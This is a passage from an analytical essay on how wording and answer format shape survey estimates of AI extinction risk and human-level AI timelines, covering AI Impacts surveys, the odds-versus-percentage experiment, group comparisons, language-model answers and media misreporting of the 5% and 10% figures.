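Writers have mostly made the choice that he recommends. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. He would rather pool the answers with equal weight on each question, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops writers from picking the date that suits them, but the midpoint of the pooled forecast is 2073, which is not near the date from either question. Adamczewski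 concedes that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". He replies that anyone who refuses to combine tasks with occupations should also refuse to combine the two answer formats, which the original reports did combine. That is a fair point, but it could equally be a reason to publish four separate results.

### Larger than most of the disagreement

For the extinction questions, the wording effect was far smaller than the spread of answers. Adamczewski's figures for the raw answers allow the same comparison for dates.

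| Answer | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The median wait for FAOL was 70 years, longer than about 85% of the waits people gave for HLMI. When the survey named the years, the typical respondent rated FAOL 40 percentage points less likely than HLMI, even though FAOL had ten more years to happen.

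Because some waits are very long, it makes sense to measure the spread in doublings. The middle 70% of answers covers 2.8 doublings for HLMI (from 7 years to 50) and 3.3 for FAOL (from 20 to 200). In a bell-shaped distribution, the middle 70% is about two standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is roughly 1.5 doublings. The medians of 20 and 70 years are 1.8 doublings apart, or about 1.2 standard deviations. A difference of that size means that which question a person got explains about a quarter of the variation in answers, compared with about half of one percent for the three extinction wordings. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to change the conclusion.

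The real-disagreement reading therefore fails here on its main claim, that wording affects answers much less than differences between people do. A weaker version holds, because people who answered the same question in the same format still disagreed a lot, and some of that disagreement follows a pattern. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, which is small compared with the 69-year wording gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found earlier dates for this group.

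The imprecise-belief reading fits the gap only if each person's range is very wide. If a researcher's belief allowed both 20 and 70 years, her range would include more than a third of her colleagues' answers about HLMI. Two researchers who answered 20 and 50 years might then hold the same belief.

Like any reliable wording effect, the gap is evidence against the view that respondents have no beliefs and answer at random. Both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the answers also responded to something outside the questionnaire, probably the rapid progress in AI that year. Researchers seem to have shared a sense that AI was arriving sooner than they had thought, without a settled idea of when.

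### From dates to extinction

Beliefs about extinction can stay stable even when forecast dates for HLMI shift. The general extinction question has no time limit, so a researcher can move her date by decades and still give the same answer. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean answer to the general question barely changed.

The date matters more when the question has a deadline. Suppose a researcher thinks full automation would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe soon after it arrived, with no risk before then. If she takes the chance of full automation by 2110 from the HLMI curve (80%), her risk by then is 16%. If she takes it from the FAOL curve (50%), it is 10%. When someone works out the risk this way, the wording that changes their date also changes their answer about extinction. Nobody knows how many respondents reason like this.

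AI researchers know more about what machines can do than about what would kill everyone. If their forecasts of capabilities depend this much on the wording of the question, their extinction estimates are unlikely to be more settled. The gap also appeared when respondents gave probabilities, with a median of 50% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL, so it is not just a result of dates having no upper limit.

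The two date questions differed in what came before them and in how far they pushed people to think about the hardest case. The three extinction questions were nearly identical and all asked for a single percentage, so their small differences can't show how much answers would change if respondents first had to work through several specific ways AI might cause a catastrophe, or several reasons it might not. The lower answers to the five-outcome question suggest that the change could be much larger.

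## When odds replaced percentages

Answers changed far more when Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in two formats. They surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and first asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

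The team then went back to the same people, as Karger explains in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024). This time it showed them about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times smaller |
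|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers fell by a factor of about 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government would treat the first as an emergency and could reasonably ignore the second.

### A shift larger than the disagreement

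The change looks trivial in percentage points. The median for AI fell by 2 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of AI researchers' estimates in 2023.

In ratios, however, the median fell by about 19 halvings, roughly four times the spread of the middle half of AI researchers' answers in 2024. Some experts disagree much more than those researchers did. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Measured in halvings, the median's fall would still cover more than half of that range.

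This is the strongest evidence for the no-belief reading. The real-disagreement reading depends on wording effects being small compared with the spread of answers, and this one isn't. The same people answered both times, so differences between groups can't explain it. If someone says 2% and later says 1 in 30 million, without learning anything about AI in between, neither answer seems to reflect a probability they had in mind.

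### A steady belief with no fixed number

The imprecise-belief reading can still explain the result if forming a belief and turning it into a number are separate steps. Suppose a woman has thought for years that AI could conceivably kill everyone but almost certainly won't. When a survey asks for a percentage, she thinks of whole numbers up to 100 and translates "very unlikely" as 1, 2 or 5. After she has read about lightning and future presidents, she places the same belief near the bottom of a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million.

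A later test by Karger's team fits this account. The team removed the rarest events from the list and asked the public again, and several people chose the lowest number available. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that they think the risk is very low. He also recalled a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at "maybe like 15%". Her optimism is hard to reconcile with that figure unless she was using 15% loosely.

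The ratio between the answers to the two questions was also similar in both formats. The median for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. The social security number experiment found a similar pattern, in which the overall level of the students' prices was arbitrary but their comparisons were orderly. However, this is weak evidence that people had a view about AI in particular, because they only need to know that a part can't exceed the whole to put AI below all causes combined.

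But if the same belief that something is "very unlikely" can become either 2% or 1 in 30 million, the number adds almost nothing to the words. That steady belief may not even be about AI, because a person who has never considered the subject could still think that dramatic disasters rarely happen.

Karger's team could test the translation account with its existing data, because each person answered twice. If people had steady beliefs and only the translation changed, those who first answered 20% should still have given higher odds than those who first answered 1%. If they had no beliefs, the two sets of answers should be almost unrelated.

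### Would AI researchers do the same?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, considers in its FAQ whether researchers who answer 5% mean something far smaller. She thinks the experiment deserves attention but doubts that it undermines her results.

She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would naturally type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but these hardly affect the median or the mean. The public's answers seem to contradict her, since at least half of respondents gave 5% or more for extinction from any cause, and at least half later gave 1 in 15 million or less.

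She could still be right if those were mostly different people. Suppose 49 people in a hundred think the chance is tiny and type 0% or 1%, while the other 51 type 5% or more, and the median is 5%. When the format changes to odds, the 49 write one in many millions, and only two of the others have to do the same for the median to fall to that level. It would be a coincidence for both questions to be so evenly split, so this probably explains only part of the fall. But we can't tell from the medians alone how many people changed their answers by a lot.

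People could also plausibly arrive at 5% without starting from a tiny guess. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, feels that being 99% sure of anything would be arrogant, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The friend's answer reflects ignorance of volcanoes, and AI researchers who have barely considered extinction could reach 5% the same way.

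Grace's best argument is that even if people who answered 5% really meant less than 1%, it would be strange if those who answered 10% or 50% were also confused and trying to enter tiny numbers. That seems right, since hardly anyone types 50% to mean one in a million, though some may type it to mean that they have no idea.

But the high answers protect the mean much better than they protect the median. In 2023, 47% of researchers answered 10% or more to the general question. Suppose they all meant it, and the other 53%, who mostly typed 5% or less, really meant one in a million. The median would fall from 5% to one in a million, while the mean of 16.2% would probably fall by less than 3 points. In 2024, 51% of respondents across the three wordings answered 10% or more, which would have been just enough to keep the median at 10% or above.

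Grace adds that it would be odd for the true distribution to have many answers above 10% and few around 5%. That pattern would be less odd if the field were divided between people who find a loss of control plausible and people who think it is science fiction.

Grace also points out that the effect is extreme and surprising and that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. There still seems to be no independent replication. The same team ran the later test with a shortened list, on the same public, and it suggests that some of the odds answers followed the examples. That supports another of her points, that the lower numbers need not be the better ones even if the effect is real. The two medians for AI differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of nearly 800 or more, but the experiment doesn't show which.

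Examples can help when someone knows how the events compare. In the same interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about both causes of death. Nobody has similar knowledge of whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than death by lightning.

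Grace's last argument is that if understanding small probabilities led people to the lower numbers, those who had thought more about AI should give lower estimates, but they give similar or slightly higher ones. However, thinking about AI need not teach anyone what one in a million means, because forecasting rare events is a separate skill. People who judged the risk to be one in a million also had little reason to keep thinking about AI, so those who continued would tend to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, a pattern the same selection could produce. All of Grace's respondents also answered in percentages.

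The stronger reason for caution is that the public sample differs from AI researchers. On forecasts that could be checked, it scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, or about the 3rd percentile, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote, in a personal capacity, that the format probably affected experts less because most had already formed views, and superforecasters less because they were used to probabilities. Another reader replied that this did not show how much less, and that with a gap of six orders of magnitude, a much smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered AI researchers' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

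### An experiment that would settle it

The public experiment changed both the answer format and the list of rare events. The format alone could lower the answers, because people usually see "one in" odds when they read about lotteries. Few people would think of typing 0.0000033%, the equivalent of 1 in 30 million, into a percentage box. The list alone could also lower the answers, either by teaching people what small probabilities look like or by giving them low numbers to start from. If it taught them something, the change in answers wasn't purely a wording effect.

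Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high. Nobody was asked for percentages twice, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed without the switch to odds.

To separate these causes, AI Impacts could divide its respondents at random into four groups.

| | No examples | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
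| Answer as a percentage | The question as AI Impacts asks it now | Tests the examples alone |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Tests the format alone | The public's second survey |

With as many respondents as in 2023, each group would have about 660 people, far more than needed to detect an effect close to this size. Some groups should see a list of common events instead, such as a die landing on five. If answers followed whichever list people saw, the numbers would be coming from the examples. If all the groups gave similar answers, Grace would be right that the public's result does not carry over to researchers.

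A large shift would still leave open whether the researchers had a steady underlying belief. One way to find out is to ask for comparisons instead of numbers, which the institute was planning to try in 2023, as Morris (2023) describes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. For example, a survey could ask whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than five heads in a row from a fair coin (about 3%), ten in a row (about 0.1%) or twenty-five in a row (about 1 in 34 million). AI researchers can work out these odds, and no one has to choose a format. A researcher who answered 5% should say extinction is more likely than five heads in a row. If she says it is less likely than ten in a row, she has a belief, and her 5% misreported it. The survey should vary which run of heads comes first, in case the first comparison anchors the later answers.

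Comparisons would show what researchers believe, but not whether any format yields accurate answers. To test accuracy, researchers can ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. In 2024, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Morris also describes plans to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and to check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another. A format that fails on bee stings would be hard to trust on anything rarer, and even one that succeeds might do badly on extinction, where people have no experience to draw on.

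## What happens when the same people, or different groups, are asked

In 2023, switching between two wordings of the extinction question moved AI researchers' mean answer by about 3 percentage points, while answers to a single wording had a standard deviation of 23 points. Some of that spread may be noise rather than real disagreement among researchers. If most of it is noise, the comparison shows only that the wording effect is smaller than the noise.

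### How much of the spread could be noise

Suppose that each answer is a stable belief plus a random error, and that the error has nothing to do with the belief. The variance of the answers, which is the square of their standard deviation, then splits into two parts:

variance of answers = variance of beliefs + variance of noise.

Reliability is the variance of people's beliefs divided by the variance of their answers. It is also the expected correlation between the same people's first and second answers to the same question, provided that they have kept their beliefs and forgotten their first answers.

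A standard deviation of 23 points gives a variance of 529. If reliability is 0.3, the variance of beliefs is 0.3 × 529, or about 159, so their standard deviation is about 13 points. If reliability is 0.8, the standard deviation of beliefs is about 21 points.

| Reliability | Standard deviation of beliefs | Standard deviation of noise | Average gap in belief between people who answer 1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
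| 0.3 | 13 points | 19 points | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 21 points | 10 points | 39 points |

The gaps in the last column are smaller than 49 points because an extreme answer is more likely than a moderate one to contain a large error toward that extreme. The gap between two people's beliefs is roughly the gap between their answers multiplied by the reliability. Both reliability values are plausible. In Converse's panel, voters' answers about electric power and housing correlated at 0.24 from one interview to the next, while some well-informed voters' average positions on several issues correlated at more than 0.8.

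Answers can be quite unreliable and still reflect real disagreement among respondents. Even at a reliability of 0.3, the 3.2-point wording effect is only a quarter of the standard deviation of beliefs. The wording effect would equal that standard deviation only if reliability were about 0.02, which would mean that almost all the variation in answers was noise. Low reliability is a bigger problem for claims about individuals. A journalist who contrasts a researcher at 1% with a colleague at 50% may be describing two people whose beliefs are 15 points apart.

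The simple model leaves out two things. The scale stops at zero, so someone who believes 1% can err upward by 20 points but downward by only one. Noise therefore tends to raise the least worried people's answers and the group's mean. People also differ consistently in how they use numbers. If one researcher always types 5 for "unlikely" and another always types 1, an analyst will count that as a difference in belief. Reliability is therefore an upper limit on the share of the spread that comes from beliefs.

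### Two answers from each researcher

The 2023 survey contains some evidence on individuals, because each respondent answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. Fairly early in the survey, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and at the end they answered one of the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues report the results of each question but not how closely each person's two answers agreed. No one seems to have published that correlation, although anyone could calculate it from the public, anonymized answers.

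The published totals narrow the possibilities for how individuals answered both questions. On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the general extinction question, 47% gave at least 10%. If every respondent had kept the same rank on both questions, 9 in 100 would have given at least 10% on one question and less on the other. If the two answers were unrelated, about 49 in 100 would have (0.47 × 0.62 + 0.53 × 0.38). A result of 25 in 100 would mean a correlation of about 0.5 between giving at least 10% on one question and doing so on the other.

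Even a published correlation would be hard to interpret. The median respondent took about 16 minutes to finish the whole survey, so many people could have remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would make their views look more stable than they are. But the two questions also differ in content, and AI Impacts says that some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments. A person with settled views could therefore give two quite different numbers.

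A near-zero correlation would still count against the real-disagreement reading, because the two events overlap so much. A very high correlation would rule out respondents picking a new number at random each time. To interpret anything in between, AI Impacts would need to ask the same people the same question again after a few months.

### The same people, years apart

*Forecasting AI Progress* describes how a team in 2019 wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, to ask again when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. These 49 answered the same question in the same format both times. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

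With so few people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave a combined date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample, and the team took the results as evidence that forecasts were stable. But the combined dates can't show whether individuals' forecasts were stable.

In 2016, the 49 people estimated that the technology was 46 years away. In 2019, they estimated 57 years, although keeping to their original date would have meant 43. They may have become more pessimistic about progress, or many of them may never have had a date in mind and thought of the technology as "about half a century off" whenever someone asked.

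The 2019 survey also tested whether each person's forecasts were consistent with one another. Someone who expects machines to outperform people soon should also expect early dates for particular achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel. Among the new respondents, there was no statistically significant correlation between the two kinds of forecast. This is weak evidence that respondents lacked a settled picture of AI progress, because each achievement received only about 37 forecasts on average, and noise in both kinds of forecast would hide a moderate correlation.

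No published study seems to have asked the same AI researchers for a probability of extinction on two occasions. The nearest thing is the Harvard event of March 2026, where 89 audience members answered the same question twice. In between, they heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, then a longer conversation and audience questions.

Audience members chose among seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%, before and after a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 61% chose the same range both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. People choosing uniformly at random would repeat their choice only one time in seven. The audience was much steadier, even though a speaker had spent an hour trying to change their minds. But they had little time to forget their first answers, and some ranges were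 20 points wide.

How much people moved depended on how familiar they were with the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Chose the same range | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 52% | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

People who had thought about AI risk for longer changed their answers less after hearing arguments about it. We would expect this if newcomers had no belief to report, but newcomers with good beliefs should also change their answers more, because the arguments were new to them. Unlike a change in wording, a new argument is a legitimate reason to change an answer. The study therefore shows that people familiar with AI risk are harder to persuade, but not whether they are less sensitive to wording.

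### Months of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to change one another's minds. Grace and colleagues quote its median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. In a smaller follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI and people who doubted the danger work through their disagreement for several weeks. Neither side moved much toward the other.

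If people had made up a new number each time, the two sides would not have stayed apart like this. Each side must have had something lasting, whether a considered view of AI, a general attitude to predictions of doom, or loyalty to a position they had already defended in front of others. A considered view fits most easily with the real-disagreement reading, but it leaves open why so much argument made so little difference. One explanation is that the two sides disagreed about things no one could settle in a few weeks, such as whether systems that don't exist yet will be controllable.

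The Delphi method is another way to have experts discuss their answers, partly to remove noise. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. They argue that the process removes disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions. If so, the final answers should be more reliable than people's first answers to a survey. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with prominent colleagues, but it can't remove the pull of the group's average once everyone has seen it, so the answers can become less independent as well as less noisy.

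### Groups with very different medians

Noise matters less when comparing large groups, because random errors largely cancel out. Group medians range from well under 1% to about 50%, but they would be roughly the same for the same question if everyone picked numbers out of the same habits.

| Group | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
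| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause named | 25% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before it began | March 2026 | The AI researchers' question, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

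Only the two tournament groups answered the same question at the same time, so comparing them is most useful. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and wording can't be the cause. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. Part of the gap may also come from habit. Superforecasters have years of practice with small probabilities, so one of them might enter 0.4% where an AI expert with much the same view would enter 2%.

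People can easily lose track of which group gave a figure. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that forecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' figure was one-eighth as large.

The 25% comes from attendees of a summit on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It is about 66 times the superforecasters' median, but much of the gap may come from differences in the question. The summit's question included permanent disempowerment and did not limit the cause to AI, and both differences should raise the answer. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, and others disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. AI had also progressed rapidly in the more than three years since the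 tournament.

The organizers had invited people who lead work on these risks, and people rarely choose that work if they think the danger is negligible. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers believe. But it is also evidence that the estimates are not random, because random answers would not be unusually high among people who have built careers around the danger. Their concern may have led them to the work, or working among worried colleagues may have raised their estimates.

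The Harvard audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so high answers were no surprise. The list of options may have raised them further. Five of the seven ranges started at 20% or higher, and someone with no idea what to say could easily choose the middle one, 40–60%. Before the event, only 17% of the audience said they were very or completely confident in their answer.

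The definition of the event can matter more than who answers. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts gave an average chance of 21.5% that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. That is higher than AI researchers' mean answer for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, but it doesn't necessarily mean the experts were more pessimistic. They counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, and an economic crisis could meet that standard without threatening humanity. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the definitions could push some risks across the 10% line they use for comparison.

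Similar groups can also give different medians when the definition changes only slightly. The 2019 survey invited authors from two of the conferences that AI Impacts has used and asked about the same five outcomes. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most of the 2019 respondents read a looser definition of human-level AI, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical worker. Perhaps they thought a less capable machine would be less dangerous, or perhaps a few people moved from one round number to another, which is enough to shift a median.

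The group comparisons therefore support a limited version of the real-disagreement reading. The tournament shows that groups can differ for reasons other than wording and random error, but the larger gaps in the table reflect differences in the question, the date and the choice of respondents as well as differences of opinion.

### The same 5% from people who had barely thought about it

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and gave an example of what each option meant. "Very little" meant that they couldn't remember thinking about it, and "a little" meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. "A lot" meant "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic."

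So people who chose "a little" or "very little" had not picked an option that described them as having views of their own. Their median answer to the extinction questions was still 5%, the same as for the whole sample. AI Impacts rightly concludes from this that worried researchers, who might be keener to take part, did not produce the 5% median.

But the result makes it harder to treat the 5% as a considered judgment. One explanation is that these respondents share a rough view with their colleagues. They work in AI and know that the technology is improving quickly and that most predictions of disaster fail. A few minutes' thought about those facts could lead many of them to a small but not negligible number. The other is that 5% is a default, the number people type when something seems unlikely but they don't want to rule it out, like titotal's imagined friend who is asked about Yellowstone.

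Grace and colleagues argue that similar answers across question versions, surveys, workplaces and regions are robust evidence that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk. Overall, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the share was between 48% and 62% in every seniority group they compared. But a default answer would also be similar across questions and groups, so agreement is strong evidence of a shared view only if people without one would have disagreed.

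Some differences between groups suggest that the answers are not arbitrary. The median on the extinction questions was 10% among people who had graduated in Asia and 5% among those who had graduated in Europe or North America. People who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. We would expect this if 5% is a default that people move away from once they have formed a view, although worried people also have more reason to think about the subject. On the five-outcome question, the median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% whether people had thought about the subject more or less.

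AI Impacts could test whether 5% is a default answer by asking the same people about disasters that few of them know anything about. If those who had barely thought about AI also gave 5% for an eruption at Yellowstone and 5% for a collapse of the banking system, we would learn little about AI from their 5%. If they gave clearly different numbers for the three, they would at least be responding to the subject.

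The published medians don't show how wording effects differ between people who had thought more and less. The existing data would allow that comparison but may not settle it. If half of the respondents had thought a lot and half had thought little, the difference between the two groups' wording effects would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. An analyst could detect the difference if only the people who had thought little were sensitive to wording, because their effect would be about 6.4 points and the other group's would be zero. A split of 4.5 points against 2 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

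The forecasts for tasks and occupations offer a better test because they were 69 years apart. If researchers who had thought a lot about the timing of human-level AI gave similar dates for both, that would suggest that thinking produces a settled belief. If the gap were just as wide among them, even well-prepared people's answers would depend on how the question was asked.

### Agreement without independent judgment

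Kauk's study of 241 language models from 33 developers shows that answers can be consistent even when no one has weighed the evidence. The models' median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave.

Averaging five runs raised the reliability of the models' answers from 0.54 to 0.85. This is the increase expected if the errors in the five answers are independent, since 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) is 0.85. By the same formula, if a single survey answer had a reliability of 0.3, averaging five answers from each person would raise it to about 0.68, provided the errors were independent.

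Reliability also depends on how far apart a group's answers are. The models' errors had a standard deviation of only about 4 points, but their underlying answers were also close together, so the errors made up a large share of the variation. With errors of the same size, AI researchers would have a reliability of about 0.97, because their answers are much further apart. Low reliability can therefore mean that people answer carelessly or that they mostly agree.

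Kauk doubts that the 10% reflects independent judgment by the models. The explanations in 18% of the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and he thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, adjusted by their developers' training. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Newer models agreed even more closely than older ones (a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5), but their estimates were no higher.

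Some of Kauk's results don't fit the idea that models simply repeat published figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13% at the most expensive. Kauk suggests that capable models might have more information about what AI systems can do, but he says the data don't show this. More capable models may also have learned more from writing by people who worry about AI. Kauk used only one wording and notes that varying it would test how stable the models' answers are. The test would be cheap and could show whether a familiar published figure makes answers less sensitive to wording.

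People can also repeat published figures. If enough researchers gave a number they had seen in headlines, each survey would partly measure publicity about the last one. The 2023 invitations linked to earlier AI Impacts surveys, though AI Impacts says the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently.

This effect seems to have been small in 2023. Researchers from the venues that AI Impacts added that year gave similar answers to researchers from the two it had used before, who were more likely to have seen an earlier survey. The answers also varied too widely for most researchers to have been copying a single number. Researchers don't seem to know their colleagues' views well either. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10% said "a lot", although their forecasts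 were decades apart.

The effect could be larger now that the surveys have had years of publicity. AI Impacts could ask respondents whether they remember seeing an estimate of the risk, and what it was. If the answers of those who remembered a figure clustered around it, their agreement should count for less than the same agreement among people who had never seen one.

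## What a survey median can be cited for

Most people who have heard of the AI Impacts survey know it by a single number. Grace and colleagues posted a preprint of the 2023 results on 5 January 2024, and within days journalists were reporting that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction, though several journalists changed what the 5% referred to.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by applying the 5% figure to AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the question closest to that description had a median of 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean answer to the question that produced the 5% figure was 16.2%.

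The most misleading error is to treat the median as a share of respondents. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that covers the 2016 survey, wrongly states that 5% of the experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The median respondent gave that outcome a 5% probability, so at least half put it at 5% or higher. If 5% of respondents had been certain of catastrophe and the rest certain it would not happen, the median would have been zero.

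A median probability is easy to mistake for a share of respondents because other surveys do report shares, and the figures look alike. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 9.7% (ten people) expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity. Neither figure conflicts with a median of 5% or 10%. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10%, worry more about misinformation, and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

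Some outlets reported the median correctly in about as many words as the incorrect versions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and TIME wrote that a majority saw at least a 5% chance.

### Four different 10 percents

By September 2026, the figure in the news was 10%. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then wrote that he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%.

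A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gave the deadline as "this decade", but the article itself attributes the figure to Hubinger alone and gives his ten-year deadline. The summary seems to have combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, which shortened the period from ten years to about four at most. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, reporting that Hubinger was giving his own view and that Anthropic had not adopted the figure.

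AI Impacts published its 2024 results the same month, with a median of 10% on the general question, so readers could have come across at least four versions of "10%" within a few weeks.

| Whose figure | The event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning: 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
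| More than 270 experts, as NDTV reported them: 10% | More than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, without further safeguards | Five years |
| Median of the AI researchers who answered in December 2024: 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |

Hinton's remark comes from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* compared his figure with the one from the 270 experts and described the experts' figure as less alarming. The experts' figure is for a far milder event, since a million deaths is about one person in eight thousand. NDTV's 10% may not be an estimate, because it appears to come from the study by Saeri and colleagues, who used 10% as a threshold for comparing risks.

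### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

Research organizations make this kind of mistake too. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of AI experts who answer new forecasting questions every month. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. An ordinary probability question about such loose scenarios would be hard to score, so the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

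The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. Suppose one expert is sure that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". She answers 23%, although she is certain that most panelists will reject that description. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. He also answers 23%. Unlike hers, his answer is a probability of rapid progress, because he expects the panel to be unanimous.

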